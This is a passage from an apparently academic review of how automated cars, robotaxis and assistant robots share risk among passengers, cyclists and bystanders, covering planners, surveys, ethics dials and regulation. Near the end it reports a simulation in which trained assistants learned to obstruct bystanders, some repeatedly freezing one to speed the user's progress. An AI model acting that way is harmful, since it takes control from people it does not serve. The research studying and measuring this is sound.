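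Like Kauppinen's theory, the first argument is hard to apply in practice because software has little information about who is really responsible. For example, a map of where people may lawfully go doesn't show what a child understands about traffic. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that the information is limited and leave the values of r for later research.

### What happened in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others made by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the automated car's risk, and a standard planner, which did not take risk into account. They weighted total risk, equality and worst harm equally. They left responsibility out because the simulated road users follow fixed paths and never react, so only the automated car can act to avoid a collision.

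They looked mainly at the 100 highest risks that each planner produced. The ethical planner put the automated car at about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but put other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk. In the collisions that happened in the simulation, however, the harm to other road users as a whole was similar under the two planners.

For the dissertation, Geisslinger ran the 2,000 scenarios with weights of 53% for total risk, 35% for worst harm and 12% for equality, taken from an online survey. The dissertation also reports results with all the weight on one principle at a time. The table gives the total harm from all the simulated collisions, where 1 is roughly one serious injury.

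| Planner | Automated car | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

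Compared with the selfish planner, the combined one cut the harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56%. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from them to the automated car, but the car took on only part of it. The car's harm rose by 0.51, while the harm to people in other vehicles, who had no more say than the cyclists did, rose by 1.07 (the third column minus the fourth).

Equality on its own levelled down. Compared with minimising total risk, it reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 0.69 but increased harm to the automated car by 5.42. The worst-harm principle is meant to protect the people who would suffer most, but it did even worse than equality and led to more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner did.

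The combined planner also did little better than the simplest rule, which minimises total risk. That rule caused less harm overall, and the combined planner reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by only another 0.08. On these figures, most of the benefit comes from counting other people's risk at all, and it matters much less whether the planner uses the total or the weighted mixture.

All these differences are based on a small number of collisions. The scenarios were much harder than ordinary driving. In a 2023 competition on scenarios from the same collection, the winning programs solved 36% in one phase and 50% in the other. Only the automated car could hit a fixed object or the edge of the road, which inflates its share of the harm.

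### Critics and successors

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) replied to the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, published in the same journal as the planner. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, they argue that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these principles may "directly oppose each other" in certain scenarios.

The first complaint may apply to Rawls. His theory was about the basic institutions of a society, which shape people's whole lives, and a rule that makes sense there may not make sense for a single overtaking manoeuvre. The overtaking example supports the second complaint, since three principles lead to three different options. Geisslinger's simulations also support it. The principles often led to similar paths, but in some scenarios the paths were, on average, more than ten metres apart after two seconds.

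Geisslinger and colleagues seem not to have published a direct response. The dissertation does contain a partial answer, that the principles conflict because each has blind spots, which is also the reason to combine them. This is reasonable, since a parent dividing a cake can weigh hunger against fairness even though the two sometimes conflict. But the outcome then depends on the weights. If total risk favours A and the worst-off principle favours C, whoever sets the weights decides how close the car goes to the cyclist, and the principles don't determine what the weights should be.

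The 2026 planner of Tolksdorf and colleagues changes the approach by estimating risk from each road user's perspective, but its collective cost still adds up the risks. In the overtaking example, it would choose A.

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, propose ranking safety above other considerations instead of weighing it against them. They interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, about the case of the late passenger, the slow cyclist and the solid double line. The experts consistently ranked safety highest. They were flexible about the line and weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against one another. The paper's framework lets a car deviate from the law when strict obedience would undermine something more important.

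Putting safety first would stop the robotaxi from choosing B over C to save time, which the weighted sum could allow. It wouldn't settle the harder choice between A and C, because it only ranks safety above speed, and A is safer for the passenger and the driver while C is safer for the cyclist.

### Where people would put the car

Perhaps the public could set the weights if the principles can't. Krügel and Uhl asked people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users by sliding it left or right on a screen in 99 steps. Moving the car closer to a neighbour made a collision with it more likely, and the middle position made a collision least likely overall. Any collision would kill everyone involved. Each person judged one of 29 situations, which varied the number of people in the neighbouring cars, whether the road user on the right was a cyclist, and whether the respondent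 was riding in the self-driving car.

When each neighbouring car had one occupant, respondents put the yellow car almost exactly in the middle. When one car had more occupants, they moved the yellow car away from it by about two steps for each additional person. So they accepted a higher overall chance of a collision to make the deadliest collision less likely.

They did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the yellow car. This surprised Krügel and Uhl, because in earlier research on unavoidable crashes, people had approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more lives but had not wanted to ride in them. People may be more generous with a small risk than with certain death. It's also easier to be generous when the risk is imaginary, and Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the study with money that respondents lose if their car crashes.

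Most respondents seem to have understood the task. In a follow-up with 108 of them, 92% knew that the middle was the safest position for the yellow car. But Krügel and Uhl had already screened for understanding by keeping only the 1,807 of 4,104 participants who answered both control questions correctly.

With one person on each side, respondents left slightly more space for a cyclist than for a car, but the difference could easily be due to chance. As the number of people in the car on the left increased, respondents moved the yellow car towards the cyclist. The instructions made every collision fatal for everyone, so cyclists were no more vulnerable than people in cars, and the results don't show that people are indifferent to cyclists' fragility.

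An earlier study by Krügel and Uhl asked 1,011 Americans to weigh the number of people at risk against the probability of harm. In a version of the trolley problem where the five people on the track were certain to die, about nine in ten respondents would divert the trolley towards the one. When the five had an 80% chance of escaping, 49% still would. Either choice then leads to one expected death, so an even split is what we would predict if people counted expected deaths. In another part, an empty self-driving car had to endanger either five road workers or one, with accident probabilities of 1% or less, and the answers were nearly identical.

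### Whether preferences should set the weights

Krügel and Uhl think that software trained on the judgements of a representative sample could count as a kind of "aggregate consensus". They draw on contract theories, which hold that a risk is justified only if the people it affects have agreed that it is acceptable. They also argue that survey answers reflect principle more than self-interest, because people give them before they know which situation they will be in. A driver who believes in leaving cyclists plenty of room may still cut past one when late for work, but a programmed car would keep to the principle.

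There is also a democratic argument that being able to measure a risk doesn't qualify engineers to decide whether other people should accept it. The planner's critics also want the public involved. In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) reviews a book in which Paulo and Kirchmair argue that, like it or not, the people have to decide whom cars should save.

Krügel's dissertation lists several objections from philosophers. Answers about hypothetical cases may not apply on real roads. Surveys record what people prefer but not why. Preferences can be racist or otherwise immoral, and most people have little experience of automated cars, so their views may change. The German results show how unreliable such answers can be. Respondents gave a fuller car about four steps less room when it was on the right than when it was on the left, roughly the effect of two extra lives. Krügel and Uhl suspect this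 comes from the German custom of clearing a lane for emergency vehicles. A company that trained its software on the raw answers would build that habit into how the software values people's lives.

The sample matched the German population by age, sex and region, but it raises another problem. Of the respondents, 93% had a driving licence and 78% drove at least twice a week. Someone who drives every day had as much influence as a cyclist over how much space to leave beside the cyclist.

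Geisslinger's weights have weaker support. They come from an online experiment with nine questions, each about two imaginary people. In the example shown to participants, the first option gave one person an 80% chance of an injury of severity 0.6 and left the other unharmed. The second gave the first person a 70% chance of an injury of severity 0.4 and the other a 20% chance of the worst possible injury, with severity 1. Both options have a total risk of 0.48, so the choice indicates whether someone cares more about equality or about the worst harm. The three principles could account for all nine answers from 81% of participants, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random, which is good evidence that many people reason in roughly these terms.

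But only 247 people's answers counted. Four in five were men, and most were young and lived in Germany or came from there. The weight they put on worst harm varied by about 85 percentage points, so few of them may agree with the average. The weights also work differently on the road, because the experiment compared harms directly with risks of similar size, while the planner first shrinks the worst harm by raising it to the power γ. The engineer's choice of γ influences the result as much as the public's 35%, and nobody asked the participants about it.

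The German respondents also cared about how many people are in each vehicle, which the planner cannot detect. Krügel and Uhl suggest that connected cars could share this information. If they did, and planners used it as respondents wished, a full car would get more room than a car with one occupant. A bicycle nearly always carries one person, so cyclists would routinely get less room than fuller cars.

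Designers could sensibly use surveys to check a rule rather than to set it. If most people, and most cyclists in particular, object to where a planner puts the car, its designers should have to explain why the public is wrong. When several sets of weights are equally well justified, public preference is a fair way to choose among them.

### Outweighing a preference and overriding a refusal

Suppose a designer counts the cyclist's risk three times to respect her preference for C. A then scores 2 + 36 + 2 = 40 and C scores 7 + 18 + 5 = 30, so the car chooses C. With four passengers in the robotaxi, each facing the same risk as before, A scores 46 and C scores 51, so the car chooses A and squeezes past her. The designer could count her risk ten times instead, but enough passengers would still outweigh her preference, as they would with any fixed weight.

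A refusal works differently. If the cyclist says that nobody may expose her to more than 6, and the software treats this as a limit, the limit applies whether the robotaxi carries one passenger or forty. Consent is supposed to work this way, so that others can't override her refusal by outnumbering her. The drawback is that limits can cause deadlock, as in the original example, where the driver's limit of 4 left no option.

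A risk ceiling is a compromise between the two. Like a refusal, it holds no matter how many people would gain from exceeding it, at least while some option stays within it. But the cyclist doesn't choose it. A ceiling of 10 allows risks above 6 even if the cyclist would refuse them, and it rules out a risk of 12 even if a bolder cyclist would accept it. A company that uses a ceiling should say that it is limiting the risk to people it has not asked, and should not describe the limit as their consent.

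Even after a ceiling rules out A, the planner still needs weights to choose between B and C. It would choose C whether it counted everyone's risk equally or protected the worst off. A designer who picks B to save the passenger a few seconds would raise the risk to the cyclist and the driver for a benefit that neither of them shares.

The passenger, unlike the cyclist, can refuse by not taking the ride. Geisslinger and colleagues think that individual users might reasonably want different weights, but a passenger who set the weight on equality to zero would also be deciding how much room the cyclist gets.

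## What a passenger or owner may choose for others

Some legal scholars would openly let passengers choose whose life an automated car favours when it cannot save everyone. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a hypothetical dial with three settings. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save people outside. In egoistic mode it does the opposite, and in impartial mode it minimises the number of deaths.

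The dial can also turn continuously, because the outcomes of real crashes are uncertain. The passenger gives her own life a weight, x, between 0 and 1, and everyone else's life a weight of 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and takes the action with the lower result. At x = 0.6, a swerve with a 50% chance of killing the passenger scores 0.30. Driving on, with a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian, scores 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of death is only 70%, driving on scores 0.28 and the car drives on, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve. At x = 0.95, the car would drive on and certainly kill the pedestrian to spare the passenger a 10% chance of death.

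Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept that last setting. They want each legal system to decide how selfish a setting may be, and would hold the manufacturer liable, along with the passenger, if the dial allowed a more selfish one.

Their main argument for the dial is legal. A human driver who stays on course and kills pedestrians to save his own life may be able to plead necessity, a defence for people who cause proportionate harm to escape a serious danger they did not create. A programmer is in no danger, so the defence may not cover software that makes the same choice. The dial returns the choice to the passenger, whose own life is at stake. She might still owe compensation, and her insurer would probably charge more for an egoistic setting.

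Necessity is easiest to accept as an excuse when a frightened driver has half a second to react. A passenger who sets the dial in her driveway is not yet in danger, and she could leave the car at home. Contissa and colleagues accept that choosing in advance removes the legal difference between swerving into someone and failing to swerve. Choosing in advance seems to weaken the plea of necessity too.

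The dial also appeals to people who think that users, not engineers, should make moral choices about their own cars. This view is persuasive only for settings that shift risk towards the user. A passenger travelling alone can accept more risk to spare a pedestrian, but her consent covers only her own risk, so she has no authority to choose a setting that puts more risk on the pedestrian.

### One setting for everyone

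The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that passengers themselves would be safer if the government chose one setting for every car. They see a free choice of settings as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by choosing selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off when all choose selfishly than when no one does.

Their example, summarised in Pan's slides *Autonomous cars* (2022), has three people in two cars, only one of which can be saved. One person travels alone and two travel together, and each of the three is equally likely to be the one alone. If both cars protect their own passengers, chance decides which car is lost, and an average of 1.5 people die. If both minimise deaths, only the person travelling alone dies.

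Two added assumptions explain why a traveller called Johanna would choose the selfish setting anyway: an impartial car gives way only if it holds fewer people than the other car, and Johanna's setting controls whichever car she is in. The table gives her chance of dying in such a crash.

| Johanna's setting | Others impartial | Others selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 33% | 67% |
| Selfish | 17% | 50% |

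If only Johanna is selfish, she is safe in the two thirds of cases where she has company, because the other car gives way. In the remaining third she is alone and refuses to give way, which leaves her an even chance, so her overall risk is a sixth, or 17%. Switching to the selfish setting lowers her risk in both columns, but if everyone switches, each person's risk rises from 33% to 50%.

Gogoll and Müller, as quoted in Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, conclude that the state should impose a setting with the maxim "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" This is a good argument for people who regularly change places. It is weaker for a commuter who always drives alone. In the example, she would die every time under the mandatory setting, but only half the time if everyone were selfish.

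The argument also leaves out people without cars. Someone who only cycles is never protected by a selfish car, so she has no reason to want one on the road. The mandatory setting would protect her from selfish passengers, but because it minimises deaths, it would still sacrifice her to save two people inside the car. Gogoll and Müller leave open whether the people affected include pedestrians.

Bracanović rejects both selfish and mandatory settings. In his view, a passenger with a selfish setting uses other people merely as a means to survive, and a mandatory setting lets the state use people merely as a means to save a larger number. He adds that a mandatory setting could frighten people, as a hospital would if it killed healthy visitors for their organs, even if it saved more lives than it took. He therefore wants cars to have no rule for choosing one life over another.

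That might work in a rare emergency, where a car could brake. It doesn't help decide on the 20-centimetre shift, because a car has to drive somewhere in its lane.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

A mandatory setting can also fail because of its effect on customers. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of US residents. The researchers paid each participant 25 cents and excluded anyone who failed a simple question about the scenario, typically a tenth of the sample.

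| Study | People | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Killing one passenger or ten pedestrians | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger |
| 2 | 451 | Sacrificing a passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved when it saved one; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Buying a car, imagining a relative on board | Median likelihood of 50 out of 100 for a car that protects its passengers, 19 for one that minimises deaths |
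| 4 | 267 | Dividing 100 points among types of software | Software that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars and 33 for buying |
| 5 | 376 | A law requiring the sacrifice | Average agreement below 50 out of 100, even when software would save ten people |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a car under such a law | Median likelihood of 21 out of 100, against 59 without the law |

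Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want others to ride in self-sacrificing cars but want protective ones for themselves. They also warn that a law requiring self-sacrificing cars could cause more deaths than it prevents if it put people off automated cars altogether.

A law requiring impartial cars could increase deaths if it even slightly reduced the use of automated cars. In an invented city, human drivers would kill 100 people a year if they made every trip. Automated cars that protect their passengers would kill 20, and impartial ones 18. With no law and half the trips made in passenger-protecting cars, 60 people would die each year. The law would save one life a year if people kept using automated cars just as much, but deaths would rise if the automated share fell below 48.8%. The difference between the two settings is small compared with the difference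 between automated and human driving because dilemmas between lives are rare.

The surveys are weaker evidence about what people would actually do. Respondents weren't spending their own money, and each question emphasized a death, which a car salesperson would not do. Bonnefon and colleagues say that the gap in Study 6 reflects opinion when the issue was only starting to become public, and that it may not last.

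Later findings are mixed. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) cites research in which users preferred robotaxis that put passengers first, which fits the earlier results. But Krügel takes the German lane-position survey as a sign that the dilemma may ease when the choice involves small risks instead of certain deaths.

Robotaxis change the customer's decision too, because a ride costs far less than a car. Deng and He interviewed 18 riders in China, aged 19 to 29, and found that most had first tried a robotaxi because it was cheap, because someone they knew recommended it, or out of curiosity, rather than after comparing crash algorithms. If the same is true elsewhere, regulators can worry less that an impartial setting would drive passengers away, at least from robotaxis.

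### Speed and assertiveness

A speed setting, like an ethical dial, can let an owner shift risk to other people. Tesla's supervised driving software, which steers while a person in the driver's seat watches the road, lets that person choose how assertively it drives. In October 2025, Tesla added a profile called Mad Max, which the release notes described as faster than the existing Hurry profile, with more frequent lane changes. NHTSA said at the time that it was in contact with Tesla to gather information, and that the person behind the wheel remained responsible for obeying traffic laws.

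That answer covers who gets the ticket, but the profile puts pedestrians at risk no matter who is responsible for it. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 48 km/h, and the car reacts in half a second and slows by 7 metres per second every second, it stops in 19.4 metres, just short of him. At 56 km/h, it hits him at about 30 km/h. On the invented injury curve used for the cyclist earlier, he then has about a one-in-seven chance of serious injury. The passenger faces almost none of that danger, and the higher speed saves them less than a minute on a five-kilometre trip.

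The passenger who picks the faster profile probably isn't thinking about pedestrians and may only be late. This makes speed settings easier to accept than a dial marked "egoistic", although they will take effect far more often.

Robotaxi riders have less to adjust. They choose a destination and can ask to get out, but the company decides how fast the car goes and how large a gap in traffic it waits for. Riders told Deng and He that the cars were over-cautious and that fixed pick-up and drop-off points were inconvenient, and some wanted to customise how the car drives. Deng and He interviewed young people who had chosen to ride, so the interviews don't show how common these complaints are. They also didn't ask pedestrians whether the cars were too careful.

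### What users cannot choose

Governments have already taken some choices away from users. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister, ruled out weighing people by age, sex or physical condition in an unavoidable accident. It also rejected offsetting one life against another, although it thought that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It further held that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who do not. This last rule excludes the egoistic end of the dial whenever the person outside the car is a pedestrian who had no part in creating the danger.

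The commission was also wary of a mandatory setting. Bracanović quotes its worry that the state would be acting "in a very paternalistic manner" if it prescribed the correct choice in matters of life and death.

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, introduced as the government bill *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, made part of this binding. It requires a driverless vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that ranks human life above everything else it might damage. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. Contissa and colleagues suggest that a passenger might turn the dial when a child is on board, but software that protected the child because of her age would break this rule. The Act does not settle how a car should divide ordinary risk between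 its passenger and a cyclist.

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a European Union report by 14 independent experts, recommends that no category of road user face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. It also recommends that the vehicles adapt to pedestrians and cyclists, who are easily hurt, rather than the reverse. A company that followed this advice could not offer a profile that made passengers safer by making cyclists less safe than they are among human drivers. It could still offer one that made passengers safer by reducing how much cyclists' safety improved, and the recommendations are not binding.

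The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles as a whole at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. A fleet could meet both aims by greatly improving passengers' safety and doing little for cyclists, unless the principles also cover how the safety gains are shared. But the Act does limit what a user can choose. To qualify as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, so a manufacturer would struggle to get approval for a driving profile that routinely speeds.

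The United States still has no equivalent national standard, although NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* reports that the agency is drafting its first major safety guidance for autonomous vehicle developers since 2017.

The agency has been blunter about emergency crews. In a letter to developers dated 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described driverless vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. It called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare cases. It told developers to put resources into fixing the problem, summoned them to meetings by the end of the month, and said it would use its enforcement powers against those that did not deal with significant safety concerns. The letter sets no technical standard, such as how quickly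 a car must clear a fire engine's path, but it makes clear that a passenger in a hurry has no say in whether the car gets out of the way.

### A working rule

None of these rules specifies which buttons to put in the car. A simple rule would be that a user may lower anyone's risk, raise only her own, and always ask the car to stop where stopping is safe.

The rule needs a baseline, because otherwise a company could set an aggressive default and present a merely fast profile as the considerate option. Increases and decreases in risk to others should therefore be measured from a default that the company can justify to people outside the car, for example by showing that each group of road users is safer around its cars than around human drivers.

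The rule even prevents a passenger from making some choices that would protect someone else. In the lane example, a passenger who is alone might want to move the car 20 centimetres towards the lorry to protect the cyclist. She may accept the extra risk to herself, but she cannot choose the move because it also adds 2 to the lorry driver's risk, which he has not agreed to. The company might still build the move into the default if it can justify the small increase to lorry drivers, since the rule restricts only what a user may decide alone and leaves the designers responsible for the rest.

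### Two passengers who disagree

In this invented example, Ana and Ben, who earlier shared a car in the fog, are riding together across town. Their car offers four driving profiles, and the choice of profile changes only three people's risks. The table gives each person's risk over a million trips.

| Profile | Ana | Ben | Cyclist | Who may choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 10 | 20 | Applies unless someone changes it |
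| Slower | 8 | 8 | 12 | Ana or Ben |
| More room for cyclists | 14 | 14 | 10 | Ana and Ben together |
| Faster | 13 | 13 | 35 | Nobody |

Ana can choose the slower profile even if Ben objects, since it makes all three people safer and he loses only time. She needs his agreement to give cyclists more room, because that raises his risk. They cannot choose the faster profile even if they both agree. These rules apply regardless of whose account the ride is on.

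Ben might reasonably complain that a nervous companion can make every journey slow. The company can limit this by offering a slower profile that adds only a few minutes. It should cap the delay anyway, because a very slow car on a fast road endangers the driver behind. If the two still can't agree, either can get out at the next safe place and take another car.

If Ben is ill and on the way to hospital, the slower profile no longer lowers everyone's risk, so Ana can't impose it.

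### A medical emergency

A passenger alone in a robotaxi develops chest pains and wants the car to break the speed limit to reach a hospital. Suppose that speeding would cut her chance of dying by 1 in 1,000 and add 1 in 100,000 to the chance that someone outside dies. The working rule forbids speeding here, even though it would prevent a hundred times as much expected harm as it would cause. The rule does the most harm in cases like this one, and a human driver in the same position might well speed and be forgiven.

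But an emergency button would also tempt people who were late for a flight. If only one press in 100 were genuine, the average benefit per press would fall to 1 in 100,000, the same as the added risk to people outside. With fewer genuine presses than that, the button would kill more people than it saved. The car also has no siren to warn pedestrians that it is coming faster than they expect.

It would be better to leave the decision to someone outside the car who can check whether the emergency is real. The car could call the emergency services and take the fastest route to the nearest hospital within its normal limits, skipping any other stops. A dispatcher could send an ambulance to meet it. If a city wanted robotaxis to exceed those limits in an emergency, the dispatcher could authorise it under rules like those for ambulances. The decision would then rest with a public service that is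 accountable to pedestrians as well as passengers.

This depends on a capable person answering quickly. US Senator Markey (2026) investigated how robotaxi companies use remote staff and found that the companies differed in the staff's qualifications and in how fast they required a connection to be. The riders Deng and He interviewed were unsure what to do in an emergency and thought that companies gave them too little instruction and support. A passenger with chest pains should not have to search a menu to learn what to do.

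### Asking to stop on a motorway

A passenger presses the button to get out while the car is in the middle lane of a motorway. She has withdrawn her consent to the ride, so the company has no right to carry on to her destination. But the car should stop at the next safe place rather than in the lane, as it would for Ana or Ben in the fog. If that place is an exit six kilometres away, she will be in the car for another four minutes at 90 km/h.

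The German Act defines a similar manoeuvre for a vehicle that cannot continue its journey. The vehicle stops in the safest place it can reach and turns on its hazard lights, with regard for the safety of its passengers, other road users and third parties. The same standard suits a passenger's request to stop, because it covers the safety of people behind the car as well as the passenger's.

The company should not be the only one to decide what counts as "safe", though, or it could rule out every stop that was inconvenient for its schedule. The screen should show where and when the car will stop, and a recording of each request would let a regulator check whether the car passed a suitable place. If Ben is also in the car and wants to go on, he has to accept the detour, because Ana's request delays him by minutes, while refusing it would mean holding her in the car.

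The safest place to stop also depends on why she wants to stop. The hard shoulder is a dangerous place to wait, so the exit is better for a passenger who has changed her mind. If the cabin is filling with smoke, four minutes is too long to wait for the exit, and the car should pull onto the shoulder immediately. The button should therefore let her report a fire or other danger in the car as well as end the ride. Unlike a request to speed, a false report of smoke would gain her very little, because she would end up on the hard shoulder.

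## Assistants and robots that serve one person among others

A robot in a home, hospital ward or office works beside the same people for years, and many of them had no part in choosing it. A robotaxi, by contrast, passes most cyclists in a second or two. The robot can injure people, for example by catching a patient's foot as it turns, or expose private matters, such as a visitor's remark about his health. It can also leave people with less control over what happens to them. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for one manager. The manager's colleagues find it harder to arrange their own work, even though nobody is injured and nothing private is exposed.

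### Several users, or one user and some bystanders

Engineers use the word "principal" for the person or organisation that an agent acts for and answers to. Two residents who share a heating assistant are both its principals, so the designer has to decide how to combine their wishes. If each resident has a separate agent, the agents also need a way to settle disputes. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a set of message rules for this. Agents announce their plans before acting, a coordinating program flags plans that clash, and a person can always step in to decide.

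Only registered participants can send messages in this system, so a grandmother who is staying for a week and has no agent cannot use it to object to a cold bedroom, even if she feels the cold more than either resident. She is a bystander, and better rules for principals won't help her unless a principal speaks up for her.

Researchers have paid more attention to people who deal with an assistant directly than to people it involves indirectly. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of large language model assistants designed for one user. They found 118 distinct risks to that user or to other people, and 123 roles that the other people played. In 100 of those roles, people used the assistant or communicated through it. In the other 23, a microphone or camera picked them up, the assistant's output reached them,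 or somebody else's files contained information about them. These numbers reflect what researchers chose to study, and most bystanders in everyday life probably never appear in a study.

### Measuring how much influence a person has left

Yang and colleagues call a bystander's loss of control "bystander disempowerment" and measure it by how much the bystander's own actions affect what happens next.

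Suppose a visitor standing in a hallway can stay there or walk to the bathroom, the kitchen or the front door. If she is equally likely to choose each option and nothing blocks her way, her choice carries two bits of information about where she will be. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and it takes two such questions to pick out one of four places. If a robot parks across the bathroom door, heading for the bathroom leaves her in the hallway, just as staying put does, so her influence falls from two bits to 1.5. If the robot blocks every way out, she stays in the hallway whatever she chooses, so her influence is zero.

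The general formula for a person's influence, E, is:

E = I(A₀, …, A_(H−1) ; S_H | S₀ = s)

Here s is the present state of the world, the A's are the person's next H actions, and S_H is the state H steps later. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reveals about the later state. Yang and colleagues add up E over a whole run, counting later moments slightly less. They do this once with the trained assistant and once with an assistant that acts at random. If the bystander's total is lower with the trained assistant, that assistant has disempowered her.

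The measure captures how much influence a person has over where he ends up, which a list of the places he can reach would miss. If a robot wheels a patient into the garden at three o'clock every day whatever he does, he reaches the garden but has no influence over going there. A designer can also calculate the measure without knowing what the bystander wants, which is useful with strangers because learning their wishes would mean collecting more information about them.

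Reducing a person's influence can be justified, as when a robot keeps a visiting child out of the medicine cupboard. A robot may also endanger someone without reducing their influence, for example by brushing past a frail visitor at speed, so a designer still needs to estimate the risk of injury separately.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about actions that increase the user's influence, now and later, while reducing the bystander's. Suppose a trained assistant takes ten more of these actions than a random one would, and each takes at least 0.3 bits from the bystander. If everything else it does differently gives back at most 2 bits, the bystander must end up at least 1 bit worse off. The theorem is mostly arithmetic and can't predict how often real assistants take such actions, but it gives designers a reason to count them. In a room with a narrow doorway, for example, the harm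 comes from an assistant repeatedly closing the doorway because its user benefits, rather than from the doorway itself.

### An experiment with 400 layouts

To see how often this happens, Yang and colleagues simulated five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. Each grid held a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each planned a path to a goal, and whenever one of them arrived, a new goal appeared elsewhere. Boxes could block them both.

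The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of capability, and trained assistants under two objectives. One objective rewarded the assistant for increasing the user's influence, whatever the user wanted. Under the other, the assistant inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. Neither gave any weight to the bystander's influence. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

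| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's influence | Trained to help with an inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without having a body | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The objective made a clear difference only in the last two rows, where the assistant was most capable. The largest gap arose because the assistant, when working towards an inferred goal, repeatedly froze the bystander if she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the bystander's movements were noise that interfered with the user's progress, and that freezing her removed it. The other objective already assumed a bystander who wanders at random, so the assistant had less to gain by stopping her. The researchers did not test this hypothesis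 separately.

More capable assistants sometimes did less harm. Among assistants trained to increase the user's influence, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant lost its body and could move any box. Yang and colleagues think it had more ways to help the user and so got in the bystander's way less often. Having no body probably helped too, because an assistant with a body could itself be an obstacle. In one layout, an assistant that could only push ended up on the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the run. In another, an assistant that could also pull built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. The further fall from 31% to 27% is small enough to be chance.

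The random assistant is an awkward baseline. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The trained assistant could have moved the box from anywhere but left it there because the user never needed that corner. The researchers' measure counted this as disempowerment, since a random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, but the bystander was no worse off than with the assistant switched off. The baseline also changes between rows. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so, which lowers the standard for the trained one and makes the 96% figure more striking and the 27% figure less reassuring.

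The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's influence as well. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 separate layouts, giving the two people equal weight. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's influence in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Across the 106, bystanders reached their goals more often and users less often. The user's loss was significant, but in the one layout the paper illustrates, both people still did better than with a random assistant. The user may therefore lose some help but still be better off than with no useful assistant. Equal weights are only one choice, and somebody has to justify them, as with the weights in a car's planner. To use this objective in a ward full of bystanders, the assistant would need to know what each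 one can do.

These percentages are not estimates for real homes. The definition counts any drop in influence as disempowerment, however small. The program that generated the layouts hemmed the user in with boxes and kept the remaining boxes off the bystander's first path, so the bystander often had more to lose than to gain. The simulated bystanders never learned from being blocked, while a real one might complain, take another route or unplug the robot. The program that estimates influence is also cruder than the formula, because it assumes that everyone else, including the assistant, moves at random over the next three steps. It therefore detects a box that is already in the way but not an assistant that is about to put one there. Still, the experiment shows that an assistant can learn to obstruct someone without anybody intending it, and that what designers reward can matter more than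 how much they let the assistant do.

### Tools for people an assistant sees or hears

Chen and colleagues' review covers loss of privacy better than loss of movement. They sort 118 risks into five groups: confusion about who is speaking, leaks of information, failures to coordinate a group, confusion about who has authority, and social disruption. No group is specifically about physical injury. In one case, a shared voice assistant could tell the next person who asked what someone else had confided to it. In another, people who shared an account deleted their chats because they expected the others to read them.

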